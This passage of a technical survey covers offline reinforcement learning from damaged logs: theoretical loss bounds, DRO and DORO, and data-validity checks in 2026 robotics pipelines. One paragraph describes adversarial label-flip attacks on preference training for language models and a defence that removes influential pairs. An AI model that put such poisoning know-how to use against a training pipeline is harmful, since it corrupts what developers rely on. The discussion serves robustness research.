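Zhang and colleagues study the case in the last column. If an adversary falsifies a share ε of the nH records and each error is at most 1, then ζ is at most εnH, so dζ/n is at most dHε. Their lower bound has the same form, but the two papers scale rewards differently, so the exact numbers are not comparable.

Yang and colleagues, who developed Robust IQL, prove a result that sounds more favourable. For ordinary IQL, the loss due to damage is at most

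(2R / (1 − γ)²) · √(Mζ/N)

where R is the largest possible reward and M measures coverage. Their ζ also includes damaged states and actions. The loss vanishes if ζ grows more slowly than N. The theorem even allows every record to be slightly wrong, for example because a sensor reads every reward 0.001 too high. Zhang and colleagues' model would count such a log as completely damaged.

This does not contradict the lower bounds. If the damaged share of the data stays fixed, ζ/N does not shrink as N grows. Yang and colleagues note that their bound then leaves a loss of order √ε, as the earlier guarantee without full coverage did.

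Their theorem also compares IQL trained on the damaged log with IQL trained on the clean log, not with the best policy. In the two-action log, weighted copying chooses right about 13% of the time when the rewards are accurate and about 8% when 20 of right's successes are recorded as failures. Its true success rate falls only half a point, from 51.3% to 50.8%, but both rates are about nine points below the best policy's.

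The formula also cannot predict the loss on a real log. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the square root is 20,000R, while the values of two policies can differ by at most 200R. The bound is therefore below that maximum only if ζ is less than one ten-thousandth of N, or less still if coverage is imperfect. The bound is useful for showing how the loss changes as the log grows.

### Sparse problems and preference data

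The factor *d* makes the damage bound large when a problem has thousands of features, but often only a few of them matter. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only *s* of the *d* features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner doesn't know which ones. When the log covers one good policy, the damage term in the paper's bound grows with √(κsε) instead of √(κdε). With 10,000 features, 20 relevant ones and ε = 1%, replacing *d* with *s* reduces √(dε) = 10 to √(sε) ≈ 0.45. The guarantee can hold even when the log has fewer records than features, but a term in ε remains however large the log becomes.

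The improvement requires more computation. The version with √ε uses a regression method that is impractical for large problems. A faster method replaces √ε with the fourth root of ε, which is 32% when ε is 1%. Even with the faster method, Tran and colleagues know of no efficient way to carry out another step of the algorithm.

Learning from people's preferences raises the same difficulties as learning from rewards. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study logs of paired episodes, with a label for each agent showing which episode it prefers. They measure error by how much agents could gain by changing their own policies while the others keep theirs. With full coverage, the error is almost proportional to ε, but the full theorem includes a factor that grows exponentially with episode length, and for ten steps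 e¹⁰ alone is about 22,000.

With weaker coverage, their error grows with √ε. Nika and colleagues say it is unknown whether this is a real limit or a better algorithm could avoid it, because the established lower bounds are linear in ε and assume full coverage.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider a common way of training language models on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred. For a simplified class of models, they can calculate before training how much swapping each pair's labels would affect learning. Their method removes the K pairs with the largest potential effect, whether or not they are mislabeled. This limits the harm from any K swaps, but someone has to choose K. If no labels were swapped, the method discards K accurate, influential pairs without any benefit.

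### What the limits mean for accidental errors

Upper bounds on the loss also apply to accidental damage, as long as the bounds' assumptions hold. Lower bounds do not predict the loss from accidental damage, because they describe the worst placement of the damage in a problem chosen to be hard. If 20 randomly chosen successes in the two-action log became failures, the probability of reversing the order of the actions would be less than one in a million.

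Random errors at a known rate are often correctable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of preference training that assumes each label is flipped with probability ε and adjusts the loss to cancel the effect on average. The same idea works for success rates:

corrected rate = (logged rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If 20% of all outcomes in the two-action log flipped at random, the expected rate for right would fall from 60% to 56%, and the formula would return it to 60%. The rate for left would stay at 50%. About 200 outcomes would be false, ten times the adversary's 20, but after correction they would only make the estimates less precise, and about 2.8 times as many records would restore that precision. The correction fails when the flip rate ε reaches one half, because the recorded outcomes then carry no information about the true ones.

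It also requires errors to be equally common for both actions. Suppose a sensor misses a third of the successes when the robot goes right and none when it goes left. Then 20 of the 60 successes from going right are recorded as failures, and the log is identical to the one the adversary produced, even though nobody tampered with it.

Even independent errors can cluster by chance where records are few. If a dataset had five records for each of 100,000 state-action pairs, and 2% of all records were false at random, most of the records would be false for about eight pairs. A learner that maximizes estimated value is especially likely to choose such a pair if the errors make it look better than it is.

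## Why handling unfamiliar situations does not protect against bad data

Ding and colleagues warn that a policy can generalise well to out-of-distribution situations and still be vulnerable to damaged data. This is possible because the two problems have different sources. Distribution shift occurs when the policy works in conditions that differ from those that produced the log, as when a robot trains in a bright laboratory and then moves to a dim kitchen. Data is damaged when the log does not match what happened in the laboratory.

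Suppose a method removed all the effects of shift, so that the robot behaved in the kitchen exactly as it would in the laboratory. If the log paired its camera images with the wrong actions, the robot would take the wrong actions in both rooms. Even practice in the kitchen, which adds new data from the place where the robot is used, may not be enough. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) reports that damaged offline data still significantly lower the performance of methods that go on to learn online.

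### Opposite responses to the same record

Damage happens before the learner chooses a policy and shift happens afterwards. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, show that this order leads to opposite strategies. A learner preparing for shift cannot know what will change, so it guards against the worst case. Writing θ for the policy's parameters and Q for a possible distribution of data, it solves

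min over θ of the max over Q near the log of E_Q[loss(θ)]

A learner facing damage tries to undo something that has already happened. It looks for a plausible undamaged version of the log that some policy fits well:

min over θ of the min over Q near the log of E_Q[loss(θ)]

For example, suppose a policy must use one gripper opening for every cup. Nine records give the right opening as 6 cm and one gives it as 16 cm. Minimising the average squared error gives an opening of 7 cm, minimising the worst error gives 11 cm, and discarding the record that fits worst gives 6 cm. If the tenth record describes a wide mug, 11 cm is a reasonable precaution against meeting more of them. If someone typed 16 instead of 6, 11 cm is 5 cm too wide, while the 7 cm from averaging is only 1 cm too wide. The ten numbers do not show which explanation is true.

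### How the method of Ding and colleagues works

Users of a return-conditioned policy normally ask for a higher return than most episodes in the log achieved. Ding and colleagues found that such policies tend to treat each return as a separate prediction problem, so they learn how to earn a high return only from the few high-return episodes. In their tests, a decision transformer scored 77.1 when trained on the best 20% of episodes in a hopper log and 77.3 when trained on all of them.

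The requested return can also become impossible partway through an episode. In a game of Pong that ends at 20 points, an agent that has already lost 19 points has almost no chance of winning by 20. The request is then out of distribution, and the network's response is unpredictable.

Their method addresses the training problem by splitting the policy with Bayes' rule:

β(a | s, R) ∝ β(a | s) × β(R | s, a)

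The factor β(a | s) is how often the behaviour policy took action *a* in state *s*, and β(R | s, a) is how likely a return of R was afterwards. A separate network learns each factor. The probabilities of all the possible returns after an action must sum to 1, so each low return in the data lowers the estimated probability of a high return after the same action. Low-return episodes are therefore useful, and keeping only the best 20% of the hopper episodes lowered this method's score from 98.3 to 90.3.

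An adaptive rule then chooses the request afresh in each state:

target(s) = the highest r for which P(R ≥ r | s) ≥ δ

With δ = 0.1, the target is the highest return that at least 10% of the estimated outcomes reach. The policy weights each action by how often it appears in the log and how likely it is to reach the target. Ding and colleagues prove that over N steps, the new policy's episodes differ from the behaviour policy's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most −N log δ. They also state that the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the behaviour policy's.

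Across nine D4RL logs, the method averaged 83.2, compared with 81.8 for the best existing method, 74.7 for the decision transformer and 51.9 for cloning. It also had the best score in three of four Atari games. In Breakout it scored 1,239 on a scale where a human scores 100, and the next best method scored 889. In the fourth game, Seaquest, it scored 7.1 and CQL scored 17.9.

The adaptive rule accounts for part of the gain. On walker2d-medium-replay, always requesting the log's highest return gave a score of 69.4. Starting with that return and subtracting the rewards already earned gave 72.2, and the adaptive rule gave 80.6. These tests show that the method handles ambitious requests well, but they used the standard logs without added damage and the same robots and games that had produced the data.

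### Twenty false returns

An idealised calculation, not one of Ding and colleagues' experiments, shows how a false return can pass the adaptive rule. It assumes that both networks have learned the proportions in the two-action log exactly, and that a storage fault has changed the return from 1 to 10 in 20 of the records in which left succeeded.

| Recorded return | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (false) | 20 | 0 |
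| 1 | 430 | 60 |
| 0 | 450 | 40 |

With δ = 1%, the target is 10, because 2% of the records reach it. Only going left appears to earn 10, so the policy always goes left. With δ = 5%, a return of 10 is too rare, so the target is 1. The false records then count as ordinary successes, and the policy goes right 12% of the time, as it would with the clean log.

The request for 10 is in-distribution because the log contains that return. The resulting policy also stays close to the logged behaviour, with a divergence of −log 0.9, or about 0.11, far below the limit of 4.6 for one step with δ = 1%. The promised improvement appears only in the false numbers. The average recorded return rises from 0.69 under the behaviour policy to 0.70, while the true success rate falls from 51% to 50%.

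That loss is small because the clean policy rarely went right. The published algorithm searches for the single best action instead of sampling, so on this log it would go left with or without the damage. If the log instead had 500 records of each action and the same success rates, the algorithm would go right every time on the clean data. Twenty false returns of 10 for left would switch it to left at δ = 1%, reducing its success rate from 60% to 50%.

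The size of the false return hardly affects the rule. A return of 2 would have the same effect as 10, because either would be the highest in the log. A learner that compares averages is less sensitive to false returns. In the original two-action log, the 20 false returns would have to exceed 5.5 to make left look better than right.

Ding and colleagues used δ = 0.1, which would exclude these 20 records. But smaller values scored better in their tests on walker2d and Breakout, so a team tuning for performance on clean data might choose a value too small to exclude rare errors. The rule also applies to each state separately, so errors concentrated in a rarely visited state could exceed 10% of its records and set the target there even with δ = 0.1.

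Rare high returns can cause the same error even when they are recorded accurately. Suppose the log contains two actions equally often. One always earns 1, and the other earns 10 once in 50 attempts and otherwise nothing. With δ = 1%, the rule sets the target at 10 and always chooses the second action, which earns 0.2 on average, while the behaviour policy earns 0.6. The stated guarantee of improvement therefore fails when returns depend heavily on luck.

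### Training for the worst plausible subgroup

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the worst-case strategy to training. Instead of minimising the average loss over the log, it minimises the highest average loss over a set of distributions close to the log. One common version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst share α of the losses:

CVaR_α(θ) = min over η of { η + E[max(loss(θ) − η, 0)] / α }

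The best η is the loss that a share α of the records exceeds. Records with losses below η drop out of the average, and those with losses above it get 1/α times their usual weight.

Lowering CVaR, the average loss over the worst share α of the data, protects small groups without requiring group labels. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the data, no group's average loss can be higher than CVaR, so lowering CVaR lowers the upper limit on every group's average loss.

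The same arithmetic gives damaged records more weight. Suppose 2% of the records are damaged and have the largest losses because they contradict the rest of the log. They have 2% of the weight in ordinary training, but 20% if training uses only the 10% of records with the largest losses (α = 10%). At α = 2%, the model would train only on damaged records.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested whether such records explain DRO's poor results on real data. They started with COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Two versions of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training on its 5,049 training records, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The team then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated the process until it had removed 1,000. DRO became accurate and stable on the remaining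 records.

Removing a fifth of the data also removes some genuine hard cases, so this result alone does not prove that errors caused the problem. Zhai and colleagues found stronger evidence by flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. This barely affected ordinary training but made both versions of DRO much less accurate and much less stable.

### Discarding the highest losses first

The remedy, also called DORO, discards the fraction ε of records with the highest losses in each training batch, then applies DRO to the rest. In a batch of 1,000 with ε = 2% and α = 10%, it would drop 20 records and average the 98 highest losses among the remaining 980. DORO selects the records to drop anew at every step, so none is permanently lost.

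The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on the group where it was least accurate. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and the CivilComments task is to recognise toxic online comments. The χ² version of DRO gives a record more weight the further its loss rises above a threshold.

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
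| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| χ² | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| χ² with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO improved both versions of DRO on all three datasets, though several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Even without DORO, the CVaR version raised the worst group's accuracy on CelebA by more than 12 points, but it lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%.

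These gains relied on group labels in the validation data, which a user might not have. Zhai and colleagues used the labels to choose α, ε and the final model by accuracy on the worst group, and they found no satisfactory way to choose a model without them. On CelebA, ε = 0.5% worked best, and they suspect that this is close to the true share of errors.

Setting ε too high can remove data about the people DRO is meant to protect. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data. If its photographs had the highest losses, discarding the top 1% could remove the whole group.

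Zhai and colleagues also prove that some error is unavoidable. If the losses on clean data have a bounded average 2k-th power, the gap between the learned model's CVaR and the best possible one can be of the order ε^(1 − 1/(2k)). This is √ε for k = 1. A larger k rules out more extreme losses and brings the order closer to ε. The lower bound applies even to a learner that knows the damaged distribution exactly, so unlimited data would not remove the error.

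### A guarantee against both shift and damage

DORO has guarantees for the model that minimises its objective, but Zhai and colleagues do not prove that their training procedure finds that model. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, prove a guarantee for an efficient algorithm, though only for simpler models. In their setting, an adversary replaces a share ε of the training records, and the trained model must do well on a shifted version of the undamaged distribution.

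They measure shift by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into another. For a model that makes predictions from a weighted sum w · x, moving an input by a distance D changes the sum by at most D‖w‖. If the loss has a maximum slope ζ and inputs can move by ρ on average, the worst expected loss is

E[loss(w)] + ρζ‖w‖

The protection against shift is now a penalty on large weights. Unlike CVaR, it does not give extra influence to the records with the largest losses.

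Damage can still distort the expected loss. Each step of training uses a weighted average of the inputs, and one extreme false input could pull an ordinary average anywhere. The algorithm therefore uses a robust estimate of the average. With enough data, its loss exceeds the best possible worst-case loss by at most the order of

‖w*‖ · σ · ζ · √ε

where w* is the best set of weights and σ bounds the spread of the clean inputs. The error does not grow with the number of input features, but halving it requires reducing the damage to a quarter. The theorem covers methods such as logistic regression with convex losses. It does not cover neural networks or policies whose actions affect later states.

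Li and colleagues propose a test for any method meant to handle both shift and damaged data. The method should reduce to ordinary learning from damaged data when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when there is no damage. They show that one earlier approach fails this test because it turns into a form of CVaR when there is no shift. In one version, it discards the share ε of records with the smallest losses and keeps those with the largest, which is the opposite of removing outliers.

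### Staying close to the data means staying close to its errors

The usual guards against unfamiliar actions are pessimism and staying near the logged behaviour, and both use the log as the standard for what is safe. Yang and colleagues warn that holding a policy to a damaged log can sharply lower its performance or lead it away from its original goal. They add that much of the earlier work on robust offline learning assumed clean training data and studied disturbances during use.

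The two-action log shows why more caution may not help. With the 20 false returns, the average for left is 0.70 and the pessimistic scores are

left: 0.70 − c/30  right: 0.60 − c/10

Left scores higher at every level of caution *c*, and its lead grows as *c* increases. The errors are among the 900 records of Left, the familiar action, which has the smallest penalty for uncertainty.

Wrongly recorded actions can make a correct action look unfamiliar. The first actions in the BridgeData V2 log are all zeros, so a policy constrained to stay close to that log would treat moving the arm at the start as risky. The survival instinct of pessimistic learners would not correct this, because it keeps them close to the recorded data whether or not the data is accurate. EDAC and MSG, both pessimistic, performed poorly when Yang and colleagues tested them on damaged data.

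Letting the policy depart further from the log would reduce the influence of false records, but it would also bring back unreliable value estimates for actions the log does not cover. A user would need to know which parts of the log to trust before deciding where to allow this.

### Where robustness to shift and damage coincide

Caution protects against some errors. Suppose one extra record in the two-action log falsely credits a success to a third action, "up", that nobody took. A learner that compares averages would choose up because its success rate is 100%. A pessimistic learner with c = 1 would score up at 1 − 1 = 0, compared with about 0.47 for left and 0.50 for right, so it would avoid the error simply by avoiding a rare action. But if the false record showed a return of 10, the score for up would be 9 and the pessimistic learner would choose it too.

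Some training techniques can also help with both a changed environment and noisy records by making the model less sensitive to small details. Blanchet and colleagues list dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, among the methods that are distributionally robust in a precise sense. The Robust Decision Transformer uses a form of dropout against damaged records. Sharpness-aware minimisation is designed to find solutions that generalise better, and it improved IQL's scores on damaged logs in Xu and Chen's tests.

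Robustness to one disturbance still poorly predicts robustness to another. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms, froze the policies and tested them under 220 disturbances, such as noisy sensors, altered friction and delayed actions. On average, the robust methods outscored the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points under the strongest. Some robustness carried over, as a method designed for disturbed observations also did best when the disturbance affected actions. But the kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well.

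Most of the robust offline methods scored close to the standard algorithms they were built on, which shows that methods designed to handle shift often provide limited protection against it. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets may cover too few of the tested disturbances, and that cautious updates may limit the gains. All the disturbances came after training, so the benchmark cannot show how the methods would perform when trained on a damaged log.

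In theory, a single set of possible distributions can allow for both problems. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, study a set that allows for random sampling error and for an adversary who moves a share α of the probability anywhere. It is the smallest set that contains the true distribution with a chosen level of confidence. Preparing for the worst distribution in the set therefore covers the undamaged data too, but the price can be extreme. The worst expected loss is at least

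(1 − α) × average loss in the log + α × largest possible loss

If the average loss is 0.10, α is 2% and no loss can exceed 1, this gives about 0.12. If losses can reach 1,000, it gives about 20, which is almost useless for judging the model.

Training against this set still gives more weight to records with large losses. Chan and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of assumptions about the true distribution. If any distribution is possible, an extreme record might be genuine, so the learner has to prepare for more like it. Assuming that the data come from a known family, such as normal distributions with a known spread, rules out many of the worst cases. With enough structure of this kind, the two approaches no longer conflict. For a broad class of such problems with one unknown centre, Chan and colleagues prove that their set is never wider than a confidence interval based on Huber's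 classic robust estimator.

Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) combine the approaches in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*. Their method considers many plausible distributions instead of only the worst one and gives more weight to those with high losses. An optional step filters out records that fit poorly during training. As with DORO, the difficulty is that a record can fit poorly either because it is false or because it describes a rare situation.

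Someone who knows the task can sometimes tell whether a recorded value is false. In the two-action log, a reward can only be 0 or 1, so every return of 10 must be false, but a success wrongly recorded as a failure would still pass this check.

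## Checks on values, timing and physical consistency

Robotics teams have published long lists of rules that could serve as the sanity check Ding and colleagues proposed. The table lists the main kinds in a workable order, with the quick checks first because later ones depend on them. For example, comparing commands with motion makes sense only once the timestamps are right.

| Check | What goes in | Rule | Faults it finds | What it may wrongly reject |
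|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and missing values | Fields, array lengths, raw values | Required fields exist, lengths fit and numbers are finite | Corrupted files, lost columns | One-armed robots with an empty slot for a second arm |
| Ranges | Each channel and its limits | Values lie within physical limits or near the usual values | Wrong units, sensor glitches | Rare but real values |
| Duplicates | Episode identifiers and paths | No episode appears twice | Repeated uploads, merged copies | Separate attempts that look alike |
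| Timestamps | Clock times of every stream | Times increase at the expected interval | Dropped frames, stalled sensors | Slow recordings with correct clock times |
| End-of-episode flags | Flags, lengths, final states | The flag fits the final state and the time limit | Time limits stored as failures | Real failures on the last allowed step |
| Rewards and returns | States, actions, reward formula | Recomputed values match stored ones | Shifted columns, wrong discount factor | Correct rewards that depend on unlogged facts |
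| Sudden changes | Each state and action channel | No jump far from the smoothed path | Spikes, lost packets | Real collisions |
| Command and motion | Commands and measured joints | Both move the same way after allowing for delay | Clock faults, reversed signs | Arms pressing against a surface |
| Joints and hand position | Joint angles, hand position, robot model | The position computed from the angles matches the stored one | Wrong reference frames, bad logging | Correct data compared with the wrong robot model |
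| Action probabilities | Logged actions and their probabilities | The average importance weight is about 1 | Selective loss, wrong probabilities | Correct logs with a few very rare actions |

### Format, ranges and duplicates

*AXIS* (2026) describes a pipeline for robot demonstrations that people record through a web browser. The pipeline rejects episodes with missing fields, incomplete metadata, or state and action streams of different lengths. Whether the lengths should match depends on the file format. Episodes in Minari, a library for offline reinforcement learning datasets, include the initial observation, according to its *Release Notes* (2026). An episode with 50 actions should therefore have 51 observations, and a check for equal lengths would reject every valid episode.

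Missing values need their own marker, because a stored zero could be a real command to stay still. In *AtomEgo*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pool data from many robots with first-person recordings of people. They give each robot or human body the same 80 slots, fill the unused ones with zeros and use a mask to exclude them from training.

A common range check works from percentiles. If q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of a channel, it accepts values between

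q₀₁ − α(q₉₉ − q₀₁) and q₉₉ + α(q₉₉ − q₀₁)

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) set α to 10 when checking about 10,208 hours of robot data. If most values lie between −1 and 1, this band runs from −21 to 21 and catches only gross errors. A common fault can also shift the percentiles that set the band. If 2% of the values are wrongly stored as 100, the 99th percentile becomes 100 and those values pass. If a whole dataset stores angles in degrees instead of radians, the band grows with the values, so the check misses the error.

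Fixed limits from the robot's specification can catch both faults. *Magic-W0* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) discards episodes whose joint values exceed physical limits.

The percentile check is unsuitable for grippers. Suppose a gripper is open (stored as 1) in 99.5% of frames and closed (stored as 0) in the rest. Both percentiles are then 1, the band has no width, and the check rejects every frame in which the robot holds something. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) and *UniWAM* (2026), which present robot models trained on pooled data, both exempt grippers from this check.

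Duplicates can mislead a learner even when every copy is accurate. If a repeated upload doubled the 100 records of the action "right" in the two-action log, the success rate would stay at 60%, but the penalty c/√n would fall from 0.10c to 0.07c, so a pessimistic learner would treat the action as better tested than it was. Format conversion can also create duplicates. Ye, Fu and colleagues warn that the two published file versions of SharpaDex, a dataset of two-handed manipulation, contain the same 28,993 demonstrations.

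Removing records with identical values from the two-action log would be a serious mistake, because it would leave one success and one failure for each action and make both success rates 50%. Removing exact copies by episode identifier is safer. *Physical Words* (2026) also removes near-duplicates, which it defines as demonstrations of the same task in the same scene whose wrist positions differ by less than 2 cm. That tolerance could be too loose for inserting a plug, where a few millimetres separate success from failure.

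### Timestamps, endings and rewards

Sensors on one robot often run at different speeds. *AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 80,000 hours of recordings of people operating 56 mobile robots. The cameras produced 30 images a second and the joint sensors produced 100 readings a second. The team's software aligned both at 10 steps a second. When a sensor has no new value, the software repeats the last one and marks the repeat with a "freshness indicator". Without this indicator, a stalled joint sensor would look the same as a joint at rest.

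Real pauses make frozen signals harder to detect. In *SCAP* (2026), the researchers removed every step with almost no joint or gripper movement from real-robot demonstrations, however short the pause. They caution that their checks on the resulting joins do not justify skipping waits for contact when the robot is in use. The *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) instead distinguishes purposeful pauses from idle time, and the Qwen and UniWAM teams keep key moments such as a gripper closing.

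Deleting frames can also create a fault. Suppose a joint turns at 0.2 radians per second and someone deletes nine consecutive frames from a recording made at 10 frames a second. The frames on either side of the gap are one second apart, and the joint turns 0.2 radians between them. A program that assumes the usual interval of 0.1 seconds would calculate a speed of 2 radians per second, ten times the true speed. Ye, Fu and colleagues therefore flag bad frames instead of deleting them and advise users not to join the remaining pieces into one continuous movement.

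An episode can end because the task is over or because time ran out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which presents a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, calls the first case termination and the second truncation. The difference changes the value target:

termination: target = r  truncation: target = r + γV(s′)

If a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step and can keep walking indefinitely, its value with γ = 0.99 is 100. When a time limit stops the recording, the target for the last step should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the log wrongly marks the ending as a fall, the target is 1. The check compares each episode's termination flag with its final state and length. It should not treat every episode of maximum length as truncated, because a robot can fall on the last allowed step.

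*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes the corrected target for time limits. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from using it, especially for the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often. Those learners gathered their own data, so the gain could differ for a policy trained from a fixed log.

If the reward follows a known formula, a program can recalculate it from the stored states and actions. A mismatch does not always mean that the stored reward is wrong, since the original formula may have used a contact force that nobody saved. The program can also recalculate each return from the rewards. With rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns should be 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If all three stored returns are 1, someone probably calculated them without discounting.

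This check misses errors of human judgement, such as an operator marking a failed attempt as a success, because the stored return still matches the false reward. Replaying the commands on a robot, as the HoloBrain-0 team do with their demonstrations, provides separate evidence. But Ye, Fu and colleagues note that replay can fail when objects have moved, so a failed replay does not prove that the original record was false.

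### Commands, motion and the robot's body

The Qwen, AtomEgo and UniWAM pipelines detect sudden changes by comparing each signal with a smoothed copy. They flag a frame only if the signal is far from the smoothed copy and its acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is also abnormal. Requiring both conditions avoids flagging slow drift. Suppose successive joint readings are 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.62, 0.14 and 0.15 radians. The fourth is 0.49 above the steady trend, and its second difference, a measure of acceleration, is 0.12 − 2 × 0.62 + 0.14 = −0.98, compared with zero during steady motion.

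A real collision can trigger the same rule. The Qwen team discarded whole episodes from InternData-A1, a simulated dataset in which the sudden changes came only from collisions. That may be sensible if the simulator handles contact badly, but discarding such episodes from real robot data could remove accurate records of accidents.

The check on commands and motion relies on the fact that a command should come before the movement it produces or at the same time. The program finds the delay that best aligns the two signals, then counts how often they move in the same direction. Suppose commands rise for three frames, fall for three and rise for three, and the joint follows one frame later. The signals agree in six of eight frames when compared directly, and in all eight after a shift of one frame. If the log stored the joint angle with its sign reversed, they would agree in none of the eight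 at that delay.

The Qwen team usually require agreement of at least 60–70% and exclude whole episodes that fall short. In RoboMIND, a public dataset from several kinds of robot, 81% of the episodes from UR-type arms failed. Ye, Fu and colleagues reject a frame only if agreement in a short window around it falls below 50% among at least two moving joints, and they skip stationary periods.

Agreement between actions and measured states is weak evidence that the data are correct when a dataset has no separate record of the commands. In such cases, Magic-W0's developers use the next measured state as the action. The check then compares a signal with a delayed copy of itself, so it would pass even if the sensor readings were wrong. Correct data can also fail the check. When an arm presses against a table, for example, the command can move downwards while the arm stays still or bends back.

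Joint readings can also be compared with the recorded position of the hand. For a flat arm with two links, 0.4 and 0.3 metres long, the hand should be at

x = 0.4 cos θ₁ + 0.3 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
y = 0.4 sin θ₁ + 0.3 sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

With θ₁ = 0° and θ₂ = 90°, this gives (0.4, 0.3). If the stored position is (0.4, 0.45), and stored positions are always 15 cm too far along the second link, the log probably records the tip of a tool instead of the wrist, in which case both values are correct.

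Such differences are common in pooled data. *SCAP* notes that AgiBotWorld-Beta records the wrist relative to a camera on the robot's head, while AgiBotWorld 2026 records it relative to the base of the arm and adds an offset for the tool. The Qwen team therefore mostly correct mismatches instead of deleting the data. The UniWAM team skip the comparison when they lack reliable information about the robot or its reference points.

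The stored and calculated hand positions can agree perfectly even when a sensor is faulty. If the shoulder reading in the example is 2° too high, the true hand position is about 1.7 cm from the calculated one. But if the software used that same reading to produce the stored position, the two will still match. A camera can provide independent evidence. The Qwen team draw the robot's expected outline from its joint readings and compare it with the outline that a learned model extracts from the video.

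### What the pipelines of 2026 removed

Wu, Zheng and colleagues adapted three of the Qwen checks for AtomEgo, covering sudden changes, the delay and direction of motion relative to commands, and extreme values. UniWAM's pipeline also compares joints with hand position, corrects reference frames, and checks for images that are black, corrupted, badly blurred or static for a long time. Pipelines vary widely in how much data they remove.

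| Pipeline | Hours before | Hours after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomEgo | 3,033 | about 2,659 | 12% |
| Ye, Fu and colleagues | 10,208 | 10,072 | 1.3% |
| SCAP | 14,676 | 9,843 | 33% |

These percentages do not rank the datasets by quality. More than 90% of the data that SCAP excluded either had no recorded hand position or could not be validated. When Ye, Fu and colleagues cannot run a check, they mark it as unavailable rather than failed. This difference helps explain why SCAP kept only 37 of 193 hours from the first version of RoboMIND, while Ye, Fu and colleagues kept almost all of their 166 hours. The two teams may also have started with different parts of the dataset.

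Of the 135 hours that Ye, Fu and colleagues flagged, 93 failed the comparison between joints and hand position. They warn that a wrong robot model or calibration could cause these failures. They flagged hours for disagreeing with a set of rules, so some of those hours may be accurate.

There is little evidence that these checks improved the resulting policies. Takanami and colleagues did not compare training with and without their filters. Policies trained on their filtered collection, and then further trained on individual tasks, succeeded in 60 of 70 trials, but that result reflects the whole system. Wu, Zheng and colleagues compared ways of training on human and robot data, but they used the same filtered collection throughout, so the effect of the filters can't be isolated. The UniWAM team describe tests of what each data source contributes, not of the effect of cleaning. The Qwen team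 mainly compare complete models that differ in much more than their data checks. Ye, Fu and colleagues state that their exclusion rate is not evidence of better policies.

A fair test would compare policies trained on the checked data, on the full log, and on the full log with the same amount of data removed at random. The third policy would help separate the effect of removing faults from the effect of having less data. The BridgeData V2 fix, dropping the first record of each demonstration, remains more direct evidence that a simple rule can help.

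Some faults are better fixed before they enter the log, because the repair benefits every later dataset, whereas a filter has to find the same fault again each time. Takanami and colleagues found that sending video over a wireless connection dropped frames, so they recorded it on the robot. They also removed noise from the gripper signals and added automatic checks for wrong instructions. For each robot, they corrected the encoder offsets, which are errors in the joint sensors' zero positions and had made policies drift slowly.

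### Checking validity before success

A team should check that an episode was recorded accurately before judging whether the robot succeeded. Otherwise, it may delete accurately recorded failures and keep successes with faulty measurements. *AXIS* follows this order, checking structure, numbers and physical movement before the task itself. Its last stage removes failed attempts, which suits behavior cloning but not methods that learn by comparing outcomes.

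A recording of a failed grasp can still be accurate. *Physical AI* gives several possible reasons why a gripper might close without securing a cup: an outdated estimate of the cup's position, an unsuitable grasp, or a movement that came too late. An accurate recording of any of these could help a policy avoid the same mistake. But if the position sensor was faulty, the recording might link the failure to the wrong situation.

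Validity checks can still remove failures unevenly. Suppose the failures on the left in the two-action log are gentle, but every failure on the right involves a collision. A check for sudden changes could delete all 40 failures on the right and raise the success rate there from 60% to 100%. Limits on duration can have a similar effect, because a robot that repeatedly misses an object often takes longer. Comparing the share of failures before and after each check would reveal this.

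Takanami and colleagues recorded whether each step of a task succeeded, then filtered the recordings in stages. They first checked that the sensors had worked and the robot had moved. After dividing the recordings into steps, they checked whole tasks, individual steps and sensor signals, and finally inspected a random sample by eye. Their filters required a success label but accepted labels that recorded a failure.

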